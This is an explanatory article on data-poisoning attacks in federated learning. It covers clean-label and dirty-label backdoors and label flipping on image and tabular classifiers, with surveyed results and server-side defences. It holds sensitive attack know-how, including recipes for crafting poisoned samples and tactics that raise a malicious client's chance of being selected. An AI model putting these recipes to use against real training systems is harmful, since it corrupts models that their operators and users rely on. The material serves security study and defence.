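# Clean-label backdoor attacks in federated learning, compared with label flipping

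## What are federated learning, data poisoning and backdoors?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. Phones, hospitals or banks each train the model on their own records, and a central server combines the results. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the approach in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind. A keyboard that predicts the next word learns best from what people type, but that text includes passwords and private messages.

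Keeping the data with its owners protects privacy, but the server's operator then has to accept contributions computed from data it cannot check. An attacker who controls a participant can exploit this. In a label-flipping attack, the attacker gives training samples the wrong labels, so that the model learns to confuse one class with another. In a clean-label backdoor attack, the attacker alters the inputs but leaves labels that still look correct, so that the model learns a hidden response to a chosen pattern. Correct labels help hide the attack from someone who can inspect the training set, but their benefit to the attacker is much less clear in federated learning, where the server cannot see the labels.

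### One training round

The participants are the clients. Training runs in rounds, and Li, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor attacks and defense mechanisms in federated learning*, divide each round into four steps:

1. The server selects some of the clients and sends them the parameters of the current shared model, $w_t$.
2. Each selected client $k$ trains that model on its own $n_k$ samples, often making several passes over them, and arrives at new parameters $w_{t+1}^k$.
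3. The client sends back its update, the difference $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$. (Some systems send the new parameters themselves, which comes to the same thing.)
4. The server averages the updates, applies the average to the shared model and starts the next round.

The standard rule for the last step is federated averaging. In the form that Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning*, give for updates, it is

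$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

where $S_t$ is the set of clients selected in round $t$ and $n$ is the number of samples they hold between them. A client with more data therefore counts for more. If ten clients with 600 samples each take part, each moves the shared model by a tenth of its own update, and a malicious client among them gets the same tenth as the rest. In a round for which the server does not select it, it contributes nothing.

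Averaging the parameters of separately trained neural networks does not always produce a working network. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition models on separate sets of 600 images and averaged their parameters. The averaged model did better on the full training set than either model alone if both had started from the same parameters, but it did badly if they had started from different random ones. In every round of federated averaging, the clients start from the same parameters, which is why averaging can combine what they learn separately.

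How well the clients' updates combine depends on how the data are distributed across clients. Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every client's samples come from the same distribution, so that the loss on one client's data equals, in expectation, the loss on everyone's. Otherwise they are non-IID. Phone data are normally non-IID because one person's photos do not represent the population's. McMahan and colleagues tested both cases with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For the IID version, they shuffled the images and gave 600 to each of 100 clients. For the non-IID version, they sorted the images by digit, cut them into 200 blocks of 300 and gave each client two blocks, so that most clients held only two digits. With the same local settings, a small convolutional network needed about 20 rounds to reach 99% test accuracy on the shuffled data and more than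 200 on the sorted data. They also divided CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, evenly among 100 clients, with 500 training images each.

Attackers are harder to detect when clients hold non-IID data, because honest clients' updates also differ from one another. A client that holds only the digits three and eight, for example, will send an unusual update even if it is honest.

### What the server receives

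The server receives updates but not the inputs or labels, so nobody outside the client compares a label with its input. Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* that the server has no control over the inputs or labels either. The labels often come from the client. McMahan and colleagues recommend federated learning for tasks where typed text supplies its own labels, or where users in effect label a photo by sharing or deleting it.

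Lyu, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy and Robustness in Federated Learning*, observe that in federated learning only the server can run a defence, and it has only the clients' gradients to work from. This rules out many of the methods that centralised systems use to find poisoned samples or triggers in a dataset.

However, a server can sometimes learn about clients' data without receiving them. Wei and colleagues describe leakage attacks in which someone who holds a client's raw gradient starts from a dummy input and adjusts it until it produces a matching gradient. The label is easier to recover than the input, because the gradient for the true class differs in sign from the others and is usually the largest in magnitude. An early version of the attack worked on batches of up to eight samples, and a later one worked on batches of 100. A server that used these attacks to audit labels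 would violate the privacy that federated learning is meant to protect.

Secure aggregation blocks this route by hiding the individual updates too. In the protocol that Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) describe in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose that two clients hold the numbers 3 and 5 and calculate modulo 100. With a mask of 40, they send 43 and 65. The server learns nothing from either number alone, but they add up to 108, which is 8 modulo 100. The full protocol adds a second layer of masks and a secret-sharing scheme, so that the server can still compute the sum when some phones drop out halfway. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, Marcedone, Kreuter and colleagues (2017) proved a protocol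 of this kind secure against a server that follows the protocol but tries to learn individual updates, and against a malicious one.

*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) describes Google's system, in which secure aggregation is optional. Each instance of secure aggregation covers at most hundreds of devices, because the computation on the server grows with the square of the number of devices. When secure aggregation is used, the server therefore works with the sum of the updates from each group of devices.

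*CQSA* (2026), a paper on secure aggregation, notes that hiding individual updates limits the server's ability to detect misbehaving clients. The masking protocol also does not check what clients submit. Bonawitz and colleagues assume that every user follows the protocol, and treat the server as the party to guard against.

So far, this section has described horizontal federated learning, the common form, in which clients hold the same features for different samples. In vertical federated learning, the parties hold different features of the same samples. For example, a bank knows its customers' finances and an online shop knows what the same people buy. In Li and colleagues' scheme, only the server holds the labels, which changes what an attacker can do with the labels.

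### Poisoning the data or the model

Data poisoning means corrupting a model by altering its training data. A client that poisons its data still trains as prescribed, using ordinary gradient descent, and sends the resulting update unaltered. In model poisoning, the attacker manipulates local training or the update itself, for instance by reversing the update's direction. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) rates model poisoning as the stronger attack, because the update need not be one that ordinary training could produce.

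An attacker who writes updates directly is stronger than one who only poisons data, because they can send any update a poisoned dataset could produce and are not limited to what gradient descent computes from the samples. However, the data poisoner needs no control over the training software. Label flipping and clean-label poisoning are both forms of data poisoning, although an attacker can combine either with a manipulated update.

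Attacks also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack is meant to keep the whole model from reaching a reasonable accuracy. A targeted attack is meant to cause particular errors and leave performance elsewhere intact. It may also need fewer malicious clients, according to the survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), since the goal is narrower. Flipping the labels of one class to another is a targeted attack that causes errors on ordinary inputs of that class, whereas a backdoor causes errors only when the input contains a trigger, the pattern that activates the planted behaviour.

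### The original backdoor and its two measures

The standard example comes from Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. They considered a customer who has an outside company train a model and then checks the model on test images. Their main case was a detector for US traffic signs, trained on a dataset of 8,612 images with three broad classes: stop signs, speed limits and warning signs. To plant the backdoor, they pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto stop signs in training images and changed the labels of those signs to "speed limit". They then trained the detector on the clean and altered images together.

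The clean stop signs are still labeled "stop", and the square distinguishes the altered ones from them, so the model learns to associate the square with "speed limit". Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of their traffic-sign models that became active only when the trigger was present. The attack also worked outside the dataset. When they stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the detector classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

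This is a dirty-label backdoor, because anyone who opened the altered training images would find stop signs labelled as speed limits. A clean-label backdoor has to teach the model the same kind of response using only samples whose labels look right.

Two numbers describe the outcome of such an attack. Main-task accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary test inputs without the trigger. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class, meaning the class the attacker wants predicted. If $f$ is the model, $T$ the target class and $x'$ the input $x$ with the trigger added, then

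$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{number of test inputs } x \text{ outside } T \text{ with } f(x') = T}{\text{number of test inputs } x \text{ outside } T}$$

Inputs that already belong to the target class stay out of the count, because a perfectly healthy model would assign them to that class anyway. Gu and colleagues did not use these names, but they reported both quantities. Their success figures cover stop signs only, the one source class of this attack:

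| Model | Average accuracy on clean signs | Triggered stop signs classified as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 90.0% | not reported |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

A customer who tested the yellow-square model on clean images would have seen accuracy fall by 0.7 percentage points and probably accepted the model. Gu and colleagues contrast this with an earlier poisoning attack on collaborative learning, which a validation set would expose because the model failed on a whole class. An operator can measure main-task accuracy at any time but must know the trigger to measure the attack success rate.

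The 0.7 points are an average over classes, but accuracy on clean speed-limit signs alone fell from 88.3% to 82.9%. A trigger can also cause errors in a model that has no backdoor. In a related experiment, adding the yellow square cut the clean model's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%. A success rate is therefore most informative when researchers also test the same triggered images on an unpoisoned model.

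Gu and colleagues gave their attacker control of the entire training process, and in some of their digit experiments they had to adjust training settings to make the attack work. A federated attacker has much less control. In Li and colleagues' description of horizontal federated learning, a compromised client adds the trigger to some of its own samples, assigns them the target label, trains locally and sends its update to the server. The server averages this update with those from other clients, and the backdoor can reach the shared model only through that average.

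### Robust aggregation

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that a single participant who may send anything (a "Byzantine" participant, in distributed computing) can make that average, or any other weighted average, equal any vector it likes by sending a vector that cancels the others and adds the desired result. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the influence of outliers. They proposed a rule called Krum. Given $n$ updates of which at most $f$ are malicious, the server scores each update by adding up its squared distances to its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours, then keeps only the update with the lowest score. With ten clients and up to three attackers, each update's score depends on its five nearest neighbours. Krum's guarantee requires $2f + 2 < n$. Yin, Chen and colleagues analysed another rule, the coordinate-wise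 median, in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018). It treats every parameter separately and takes the middle value across clients. If five clients propose 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 9 for one parameter, the mean is 1.96 and the median is 0.2.

MultiKrum extends Krum by using several updates instead of one, and practitioners often prefer it. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) gave the first proof of its robustness in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. Krum's original proof assumes that honest updates are independent draws from the same distribution, which is not the case in federated learning when clients' data are non-IID. Both Krum and the median also need each client's update separately, so a server cannot simply apply them when secure aggregation gives it only the sum.

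## What makes a poisoned sample clean-label?

A training sample consists of an input $x$ and a label $y$, and an attacker can alter either or both. Take a classifier that sorts photos into classes including "bird" and "aeroplane", and an attacker who wants it to mistake aeroplanes for birds. Aeroplane is the source class and bird is the target class. In the notation of Wei and colleagues, the three poisoning operations are:

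| Attack | Operation | The attacker starts from | The training set then contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | $(x, y) \to (x, y')$ | an aeroplane photo | the same photo, labelled "bird" |
| Dirty-label backdoor | $(x, y) \to (x', y')$ | an aeroplane photo | the aeroplane with a small pattern in one corner, labelled "bird" |
| Clean-label backdoor | $(x, y) \to (x', y)$ | a bird photo | the bird, slightly distorted and with the pattern, labelled "bird" |

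The symbol $y$ stands for "aeroplane" in the first two rows and "bird" in the last because the attacker starts from different photos. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) distinguishes dirty-label from clean-label backdoors by the original class of the poisoned samples. In a dirty-label attack, the samples come from other classes and the attacker relabels them. In a clean-label attack, they already belong to the target class. The paper's example of a dirty label is a tweet full of hate speech labelled "no hate speech", which would make any reader suspicious.

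Using images from the target class makes the attack harder. A photo of a bird already fits its label, so the model can learn to classify it without relying on the corner pattern. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) therefore distort the photo to make the bird harder to recognise before they add the pattern.

An attacker can perform the operation $(x, y) \to (x', y)$ without using a pattern. In Wei and colleagues' version, the attacker overlays a faint copy of an image from another class, $x^*$, on the original, so that $x' = x + \beta x^*$ with $\beta$ usually below 0.5. The aim is to make the model rely on the overlaid features instead of the original ones.

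### Labels and triggers are separate choices

The formulas describe only the training set. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, also consider what the attacker must do after training. Some attacks need no access to the inputs that the finished model receives. A backdoor does, because someone has to put the trigger on the input. An attacker therefore makes two independent choices, whether to change labels and whether to use a trigger:

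| | No trigger | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| **Labels changed** | Label flipping: aeroplanes in general become "birds" | Dirty-label backdoor: images with the pattern become "birds" |
| **Labels kept** | Clean-label targeted poisoning: one chosen aeroplane photo becomes a "bird" | Clean-label backdoor: images with the pattern become "birds" |

Label flipping causes errors on ordinary inputs, so researchers measure its success differently from a backdoor's. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) covers both attacks. In its label-flipping attack, malicious clients relabel circles as donuts, and the success rate is the share of 500 clean circle images that the model classifies as donuts. The backdoor's success rate is based on roughly 4,500 images. The poisoning percentage is a share of the 1,381 circle training samples for label flipping, but of all 12,310 training samples for the backdoor. Poisoning 138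 samples would therefore count as 10% for label flipping and about 1% for the backdoor, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

*SABRE-FL* (2025) describes a federated backdoor in which the attacker adds an invisible trigger to images and relabels them as the target class. This attack is dirty-label because the new labels are wrong. Turner and colleagues, by contrast, first tested their clean-label backdoor with a fully visible black-and-white pattern, and treated a fainter trigger as a separate improvement. The visible pattern left the labels correct, since an image of a bird with the pattern in one corner still shows a bird.

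The best-known clean-label attack without a trigger comes from Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. Suppose that the attacker wants the model to classify one particular aeroplane photo $t$ as a bird. They take a bird photo $b$ and look for a poisoned image $p$ that solves

$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x) - f(t)\|^2 + \beta \|x - b\|^2$$

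where $f(x)$ is the network's internal representation of $x$ just before the final layer. The first term pulls the representation of the poisoned image towards that of the aeroplane. The second keeps its pixels close to the original bird photo, so that a person would still label it "bird". A model trained on $p$ learns to classify that region of the representation as "bird", and the unaltered aeroplane photo may fall inside it.

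Shafahi and colleagues tried this on a classifier of dogs and fish with 900 training images per class. A single poisoned image was enough in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target photo, and test accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average. The attack was easier because they retrained only the final layer, which had more weights than there were training images. When they retrained all of another network, they used about 50 poisoned images and succeeded in at most 60% of attempts.

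This attack targets only a photo the attacker chose in advance, and the attacker adds nothing to that photo at test time. They cannot make the model label a new aeroplane photo "bird" by adding a pattern to it. The attack is therefore not a backdoor, although Shafahi and colleagues write that the target photo gains a "backdoor" into the wrong class.

### Who decides that a label is correct?

Turner and colleagues call an attack label-consistent if all the poisoned samples in the training set appear correctly labelled to a human. A single image that obviously shows an aeroplane but is labelled "bird" would disqualify the attack. Because the samples only have to appear correctly labelled, the definition depends on what an inspector would notice.

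Other definitions depend on who controls the labels. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines clean-label poisoning as an attack in which the adversary controls training examples but not their labels. Its example is malware classification, where an attacker can submit files to a threat-intelligence platform but antivirus software assigns the labels. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes a similar constraint in active learning, where a model selects samples for people to label. The attacker cannot flip those labels and must also avoid making the annotators suspicious.

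When an outsider supplies data and someone else labels it, poisoned samples usually have labels that the attacker does not control and that look correct. These two properties do not go together in federated learning. Goldblum and colleagues note that it is reasonable to assume a malicious client completely controls its inputs and labels. Such a client is not a clean-label attacker by NIST's definition, but it can be one by Turner and colleagues' criterion if it leaves the labels alone. Conversely, if antivirus software mislabels an attacker's file, the label is wrong even though the attacker did not touch it.

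Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2021), in *Robust learning under clean-label attack*, define clean-label without a human judge. They assume that a true labelling function exists and call an attacker clean-label if every sample it adds agrees with that function, so the samples can be entirely genuine. In one of their examples, the inputs are points between 0 and 1, and the correct label for every point is "negative". The learning algorithm predicts "positive" on the longest stretch without training points. To make it misclassify 0.5, the attacker adds correctly labelled points elsewhere until the stretch around 0.5 is the longest.

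Blum and colleagues' definition of "clean-label" is exact, but it requires every input to have a correct label. They analyze only problems where some function available to the learner fits all the labels, because they consider it unclear how best to define the term for other problems.

### Hard cases

Strong distortions can leave people disagreeing about an image's label. Turner and colleagues limit the distortion with a parameter $\varepsilon$, and as they raise it the images go from slightly perturbed to visibly incorrect. Stronger distortions also make the attack more successful, so an attacker has a reason to distort the images as much as possible. Turner and colleagues settled on $\varepsilon = 300$, measured as Euclidean distance with pixel values from 0 to 255. This is a change of about 5 per value if spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. They found that every image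 they inspected at this setting matched its label, but they were judging their own attack. A stricter test would be to have people who had not seen the labels name the class, and to count any image they disagreed on as failing the criterion.

A poisoned image can also look damaged even when its label looks correct. Goldblum and colleagues list "true clean-label attacks" as an open problem because existing attacks often visibly corrupt the images. A grainy photo of a bird labelled "bird" meets Turner and colleagues' criterion, but an inspector might still remove it.

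A person may not be able to recognise the class of a tabular sample by looking at it. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that classifies safety messages between vehicles as benign or malicious, using up to 22 features such as position, speed and acceleration. The attacker takes 10% of the benign messages, overwrites their most informative features with extreme values from malicious messages (above the 99th percentile), and leaves the label as "benign".

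Sagduyu and colleagues call this attack clean-label because it leaves the label unchanged, but "label-preserving" would be more accurate. A benign message in their dataset is one that is physically consistent, and a message may no longer be consistent after the attacker overwrites several of its features. Their defence looks for features that do not fit the label. It scores each message labelled benign on several signs, including its distance from typical benign messages and the labels of its 11 nearest neighbours, and relabels the most suspicious ones as malicious. If relabelling is the right correction, the attacker's labels were no longer correct.

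Whether the attack uses a trigger is also debatable. Sagduyu and colleagues say it has no learned trigger, but they measure success by making the same replacements in malicious test messages. An attacker would therefore have to make those replacements in each message to get it past the detector. The fixed values work as a trigger, so the attack is closer to a backdoor than to targeted poisoning.

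A backdoor's trigger can also be a feature already in the image. Lyu and colleagues mention federated attacks that make a classifier assign a chosen label to images with certain features. Suppose that an attacker relabels only aeroplanes with red tails as birds, wanting errors only on those aeroplanes. The red tail is the trigger, so this is a dirty-label backdoor even though the attacker has altered only labels. Label flipping uses the same operation, $(x, y) \to (x, y')$, and the two attacks differ in which samples the attacker relabels. The more common red tails are among aeroplanes, the more the attack resembles ordinary label flipping, so there is no sharp boundary between the two.

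Everyday objects can also serve as triggers. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) cites earlier work in which backdoors triggered by eyeglasses or scarves survived changes of viewpoint, but notes that such attacks remain largely unexplored in federated learning with robust aggregation. In principle, a natural trigger lets an attacker leave both the input and the label unaltered, for example by photographing the target person wearing the glasses and labelling every photo truthfully. Only the selection of samples would be malicious, as in Blum and colleagues' example, and someone checking labels would find nothing wrong. However, the model might just recognise the face and ignore the glasses.

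### Conflicting terminology

Papers on federated learning use these terms inconsistently. Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025), in *GShield*, list clean-label and dirty-label as two variants of label flipping, even though their clean-label attacker cannot change labels and might add noise to the inputs instead. Goldblum and colleagues say explicitly that label flipping is not clean-label. Sameera and colleagues designed their defence for ordinary label flipping, so its results do not show how well it would stop a clean-label backdoor.

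Surveys also classify the attacks differently. Lyu and colleagues divide backdoors into clean-label and dirty-label attacks. Wei and colleagues divide all data poisoning this way and give backdoors as an example of the dirty-label kind, so their scheme has no category for clean-label backdoors. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) combines this distinction with the one between targeted and untargeted attacks, and classifies label flipping as dirty-label. Older papers may not use the term "clean-label". Turner and colleagues found similar attacks called "defensible", "plausible" and "visually indistinguishable".

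From here on, "label flipping" means changing labels and leaving inputs untouched. "Clean-label poisoning" means altering inputs so that their labels still look correct to a person, whether or not the attacker could have changed them. It is a "clean-label backdoor" only if a trigger activates the planted behaviour. "Dirty-label" refers only to backdoors, though some of the papers also use it for label flipping. For data that no person can judge by eye, such as the vehicle messages, "clean-label" is the researchers' description and means only that the attacker left the label unchanged.

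## How does label flipping work in federated learning, and what trace does it leave?

To flip labels, a client only has to edit its own dataset. Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, studied a version in which each malicious client relabels every source-class sample it holds as the target class. The attacker doesn't need to know the model's architecture or the other clients' data, so a non-expert could do it.

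Tolpegin and colleagues simulated 50 clients, of which the server selected five in each of 200 rounds. They split CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (greyscale images of ten kinds of clothing) evenly and at random across the clients, so the data were IID. They then made between 2% and 50% of the clients malicious and repeated each experiment ten times. Their main measure was source-class recall, the share of source-class test images that the model still classifies correctly. The table gives the loss in percentage points for three of their six source and target pairs:

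| Malicious clients | Dog → cat (CIFAR-10) | Trouser → dress (Fashion-MNIST) | Shirt → T-shirt (Fashion-MNIST) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 0.12 | −1 (a gain) |
| 4% | 3.21 | 0.42 | 2.19 |
| 10% | 7.92 | 2.27 | 7.34 |
| 20% | 25.4 | 2.41 | 9.81 |
| 30% | 49.5 | 40.3 | 19.9 |
| 40% | 69.2 | 45.4 | 39 |
| 50% | 69.2 | 42 | 43.4 |

When 40% of clients were malicious, recall on dogs was 0%, but overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. Dogs are a tenth of the test set, and the model used to classify 69% of them correctly, so getting them all wrong would by itself lower overall accuracy by about 7 points. The actual drop was smaller, presumably because the model also stopped mistaking cats for dogs. When 10% of clients were malicious, recall on the target class rose slightly for all six pairs, and recall on the other eight classes changed by at most 0.34 points in total.

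An operator who tracks only overall accuracy could therefore miss label flipping. Checking accuracy for each class on correctly labelled test images would reveal it, because the errors occur on ordinary inputs, unlike those caused by a backdoor.

A few malicious clients have a modest effect. In Tolpegin and colleagues' tables, recall on Fashion-MNIST falls by at most about 7 points with 4% malicious clients and about 10 points with 10%, although they write that the drops are about 10% and 20%. Contrary to what the researchers expected, the classes the model already confused were not the easiest to attack. The unpoisoned model mistook 200 of the 1,000 test images of dogs for cats but only 16 of the 1,000 aeroplanes for birds. Yet with 40% malicious clients, aeroplanes lost 73 points of recall, more than dogs did.

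### Early and late poisoning

When malicious clients took part only in the first 75 rounds, source-class recall dropped during those rounds and then recovered quickly. The final models were about as good as unpoisoned ones, although a few CIFAR-10 runs needed another 50 to 100 rounds to reach that level.

When malicious clients took part only from round 75 onwards, recall swung sharply from one round to the next, depending on how many of them the server had just selected. With five malicious clients among 50 and random selection, about 58% of rounds contain no attacker at all, and honest clients can repair much of the damage in those rounds. The composition of the last round therefore matters a great deal:

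| Pair | Recall with an attacker in the final round | Recall without one |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane → bird | 73.90% | 82.45% |
| Dog → cat | 57.50% | 73.10% |
| Trouser → dress | 84.32% | 96.25% |
| Coat → shirt | 51.50% | 89.60% |

Attackers can improve their odds of being selected by being available when other clients are not. Google's keyboard training only uses phones that are charging and on Wi-Fi, so a malicious device that always meets these conditions is more likely to be selected during the day, when fewer other phones qualify. Tolpegin and colleagues simulated this by raising the probability that each selected client was malicious. At a probability of 0.9, with at least 10% of all clients malicious, source-class recall fell by more than 20 points on average over the poisoned rounds.

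### The share of the class matters more than the share of clients

In these IID experiments, 40% malicious clients also meant 40% relabelled source-class data. The two can differ widely when clients hold non-IID data. *Federated Art Chase*, which had malicious clients relabel circles as donuts, used ten clients with different mixtures of drawings and selected all of them in every round:

| Malicious clients | Share of all circle samples relabelled | Circles classified as donuts |
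|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0.6% |
| 1 of 10 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 3 of 10 | 64.3% | 12.6% |
| 5 of 10 | 21.4% | 0.6% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 97.8% |

The five malicious clients had no effect because they held few of the circles between them, whereas those in the run with three had an effect because they held most of the circles. The paper's explanation is that federated averaging approximately minimises the loss on all clients' pooled data, and predicting "donut" for circles gives a lower loss only when most circles carry that label.

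Tolpegin and colleagues reduced recall on dogs to zero without relabelling a majority of them. Their setup differed from that of *Federated Art Chase* in several ways that could explain this. They trained the whole network, whereas *Federated Art Chase* started from an accurate model and trained only its last layer. They also averaged updates from only five clients at a time. If 20 of 50 clients are malicious, attackers outnumber honest clients in about 31% of randomly selected groups of five.

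### The trace in the output layer

The last layer of a classifier has one row of weights for each class. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of numbers, its feature vector $h$. Row $k$ then gives class $k$ the score $z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Training reduces the cross-entropy loss $L = -\log p_y$, where $y$ is the label. Inserting the softmax gives $L = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The derivative of the second term with respect to $z_k$ is $p_k$, and the first term contributes $-1$ if $k$ is the label and nothing otherwise. Since $z_k$ depends on the weights $w_k$ through $h$, the gradient for row $k$ is

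$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} = (p_k - \mathbf{1}[k = y])\, h$$

where $\mathbf{1}[k = y]$ equals 1 if $k$ is the label and 0 otherwise. The factor in brackets is negative for the labelled class and positive for every other class. Gradient descent moves the weights against the gradient, so it raises the score of the labelled class and lowers the others.

Suppose that there are three classes (source, target and other) and that the shared model gives a source-class image the probabilities 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. These numbers are illustrative. An honest client and a label flipper train on the same image and get these factors:

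| Label on the image | Source row | Target row | Other row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source (honest) | 0.90 − 1 = −0.10 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Target (flipped) | +0.90 | 0.05 − 1 = −0.95 | +0.05 |

Flipping the label reverses the factor's sign in the source and target rows. It also makes the factor's magnitude nine times as large in the source row and 19 times as large in the target row. The factor in the other row doesn't change. A correctly labeled sample, even a poisoned one, produces factors with the same signs as an honest sample of its class.

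The contrast grows as the shared model improves. If the model gives the image a probability of 0.99 for the source class, the factor in the source row is −0.01 with the honest label and +0.99 with the flipped one. As the malicious client's copy of the model learns the false labels during local training, its gradients shrink too. However, the client starts the next round from the shared model, and if honest clients have kept that model accurate, the false labels produce large gradients again.

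Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022), in *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, measured this trace in a network with about 11 million parameters. They had the same client train once on honest CIFAR-10 data and once with cats relabelled as dogs, and then compared the two updates:

| Part of the update | Angle between honest and poisoned versions |
|---|---|
| Whole update | 0.41° |
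| Output layer | 69.19° |
| Source and target rows | 115° |
| Remaining output rows | 18° |

An angle above 90° means the updates partly oppose each other, as expected from the reversed signs. In the source and target rows, the poisoned gradient was also almost three times as large as the honest one. Over the whole network, however, the two updates were practically identical. Jebreel and colleagues explain that early layers extract features common to many classes and that many parameters in a large network are redundant, so the change in a few output rows barely affects a comparison of the whole updates.

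This helps explain why researchers disagree about how visible label flipping is. *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs* (2026) describes it as "largely indistinguishable from benign training to the server". The measurements support that description if the server compares whole updates of a large classifier, but contradict it if the server looks at the right output rows. The paper studies generators that produce images of a requested class, so the classifier formula does not directly apply to them.

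### Separating the updates

Tolpegin and colleagues based their defence on the output layer. For each class that might be under attack, the server takes the parameters feeding that class's output from every client's update. It collects these over many rounds, puts them on a common scale and applies principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most. Each update is then plotted as a point along the first two directions. For both datasets, malicious and honest updates formed visibly separate clusters, even when only 2% of clients were malicious and updates from 190 rounds were plotted together.

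Their published algorithm ends with the plot and has no rule for deciding which cluster is malicious. They report no detection or false-alarm rates. They tested only IID data and clients that relabelled all their source-class samples, and left non-IID data and partial flipping for later work.

Jebreel and colleagues automated the choice:

1. The server adds up the size of the gradients in each output row across clients. It takes the two largest rows as the probable source and target classes.
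2. It extracts those two rows from each client's update and divides the clients into two clusters.
3. It scores each cluster by multiplying its share of the clients by a measure of how widely its updates spread in direction. Attackers who share a goal tend to send similar updates, so the server treats the cluster with the lower score as malicious.
4. It averages the updates from the other cluster.

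The experiments included up to 50% attackers and compared the new method with robust aggregation rules. On IID MNIST with a small network of about 22,000 parameters, most of the rules withstood up to 40% attackers, and plain federated averaging also did well. CIFAR-10 with the large network was harder. The median and MultiKrum, which operate on whole updates, became less effective as the number of attackers grew. With IID data, only the new method and FoolsGold, an older defence that penalises clients whose output-layer updates are too similar, remained effective. FoolsGold also failed when each client had a moderately different mixture of classes.

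In that last setting, Jebreel and colleagues also measured how much source-class accuracy fluctuated during training by dividing its standard deviation by its mean. With 40% attackers, this ratio was 0.15 for their method, 0.28 for plain averaging and 0.45 for MultiKrum. Without an attack, it was 0.14 for plain averaging.

The method always discards one of the two clusters, so it excludes honest clients whenever there are no attackers. This did little harm to stability in the attack-free tests, but it could matter if the discarded clients held rare data. Both this method and the principal component analysis need each client's separate update, so secure aggregation would block them.

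### Non-IID data

An honest client can produce a similar trace if its data are unusual. Suppose a client holds only target-class images, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.05 for source, 0.90 for target and 0.05 for other. The factors are then +0.05, −0.10 and +0.05, which have the same signs as those of the flipped sample in the earlier example but are much smaller.

Jebreel and colleagues found this resemblance when they gave each of 100 clients a single MNIST digit. Ten clients held sevens, and four of these relabelled them as ones. The four malicious updates were close to those of the honest clients that held ones. For such data, the defence uses a clustering method that can form a separate group for each digit. If two groups have their largest gradient in the same output row, the server discards the smaller group. It also discards any client that fits no group. This works only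 if there are fewer attackers than honest clients with the target class. The server also has to know how the data are distributed to choose the right procedure. Jebreel and colleagues suggest asking clients which classes they hold or inferring this from the signs of their gradients, but both reveal something about private data.

*Honest Score Client Selection Scheme* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested principal component analysis on client updates from Fashion-MNIST. When the clients' data was IID, the malicious updates stood apart from a tight group of honest ones. When the data had a 90% bias towards certain classes, the honest updates were far apart and the malicious ones no longer stood out.

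### Checking accuracy class by class

Li, Chen and colleagues therefore proposed testing the clients' models instead of comparing their updates. Their server holds a clean, correctly labelled dataset with equal numbers of examples from each class, about 5% the size of the training data. It measures the shared model's accuracy on each class and assigns the class a risk of one minus that accuracy. It then measures each client's model on each class, multiplies the accuracy by the class's risk, and adds up the results to get the client's honest score. The server averages only the models from the clients with the highest scores.

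In the paper's example with three classes, the class risks are 0.76, 0.45 and 0.43. One client's accuracies on these classes are 0.71, 0.82 and 0.65, and another's are 0.41, 0.80 and 0.97, so both average about 73%. Multiplying each accuracy by its class's risk and adding the results gives honest scores of 1.19 and 1.09. The second client scores lower because it does badly on the class with the highest risk.

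The test of the scheme used 20 clients, five of which relabelled fives as eights in MNIST. With a 90% bias in the clients' data, accuracy on fives was 66% with honest scores, 2% with the median and 0% with Krum. An unpoisoned model trained on IID data reached only about 60%, because the network was very simple. Krum and the median also scored 0% on nines, which the attack did not target, so at least some of their failure came from discarding honest clients with unusual data. The experiment does not separate this from the effect of the attack.

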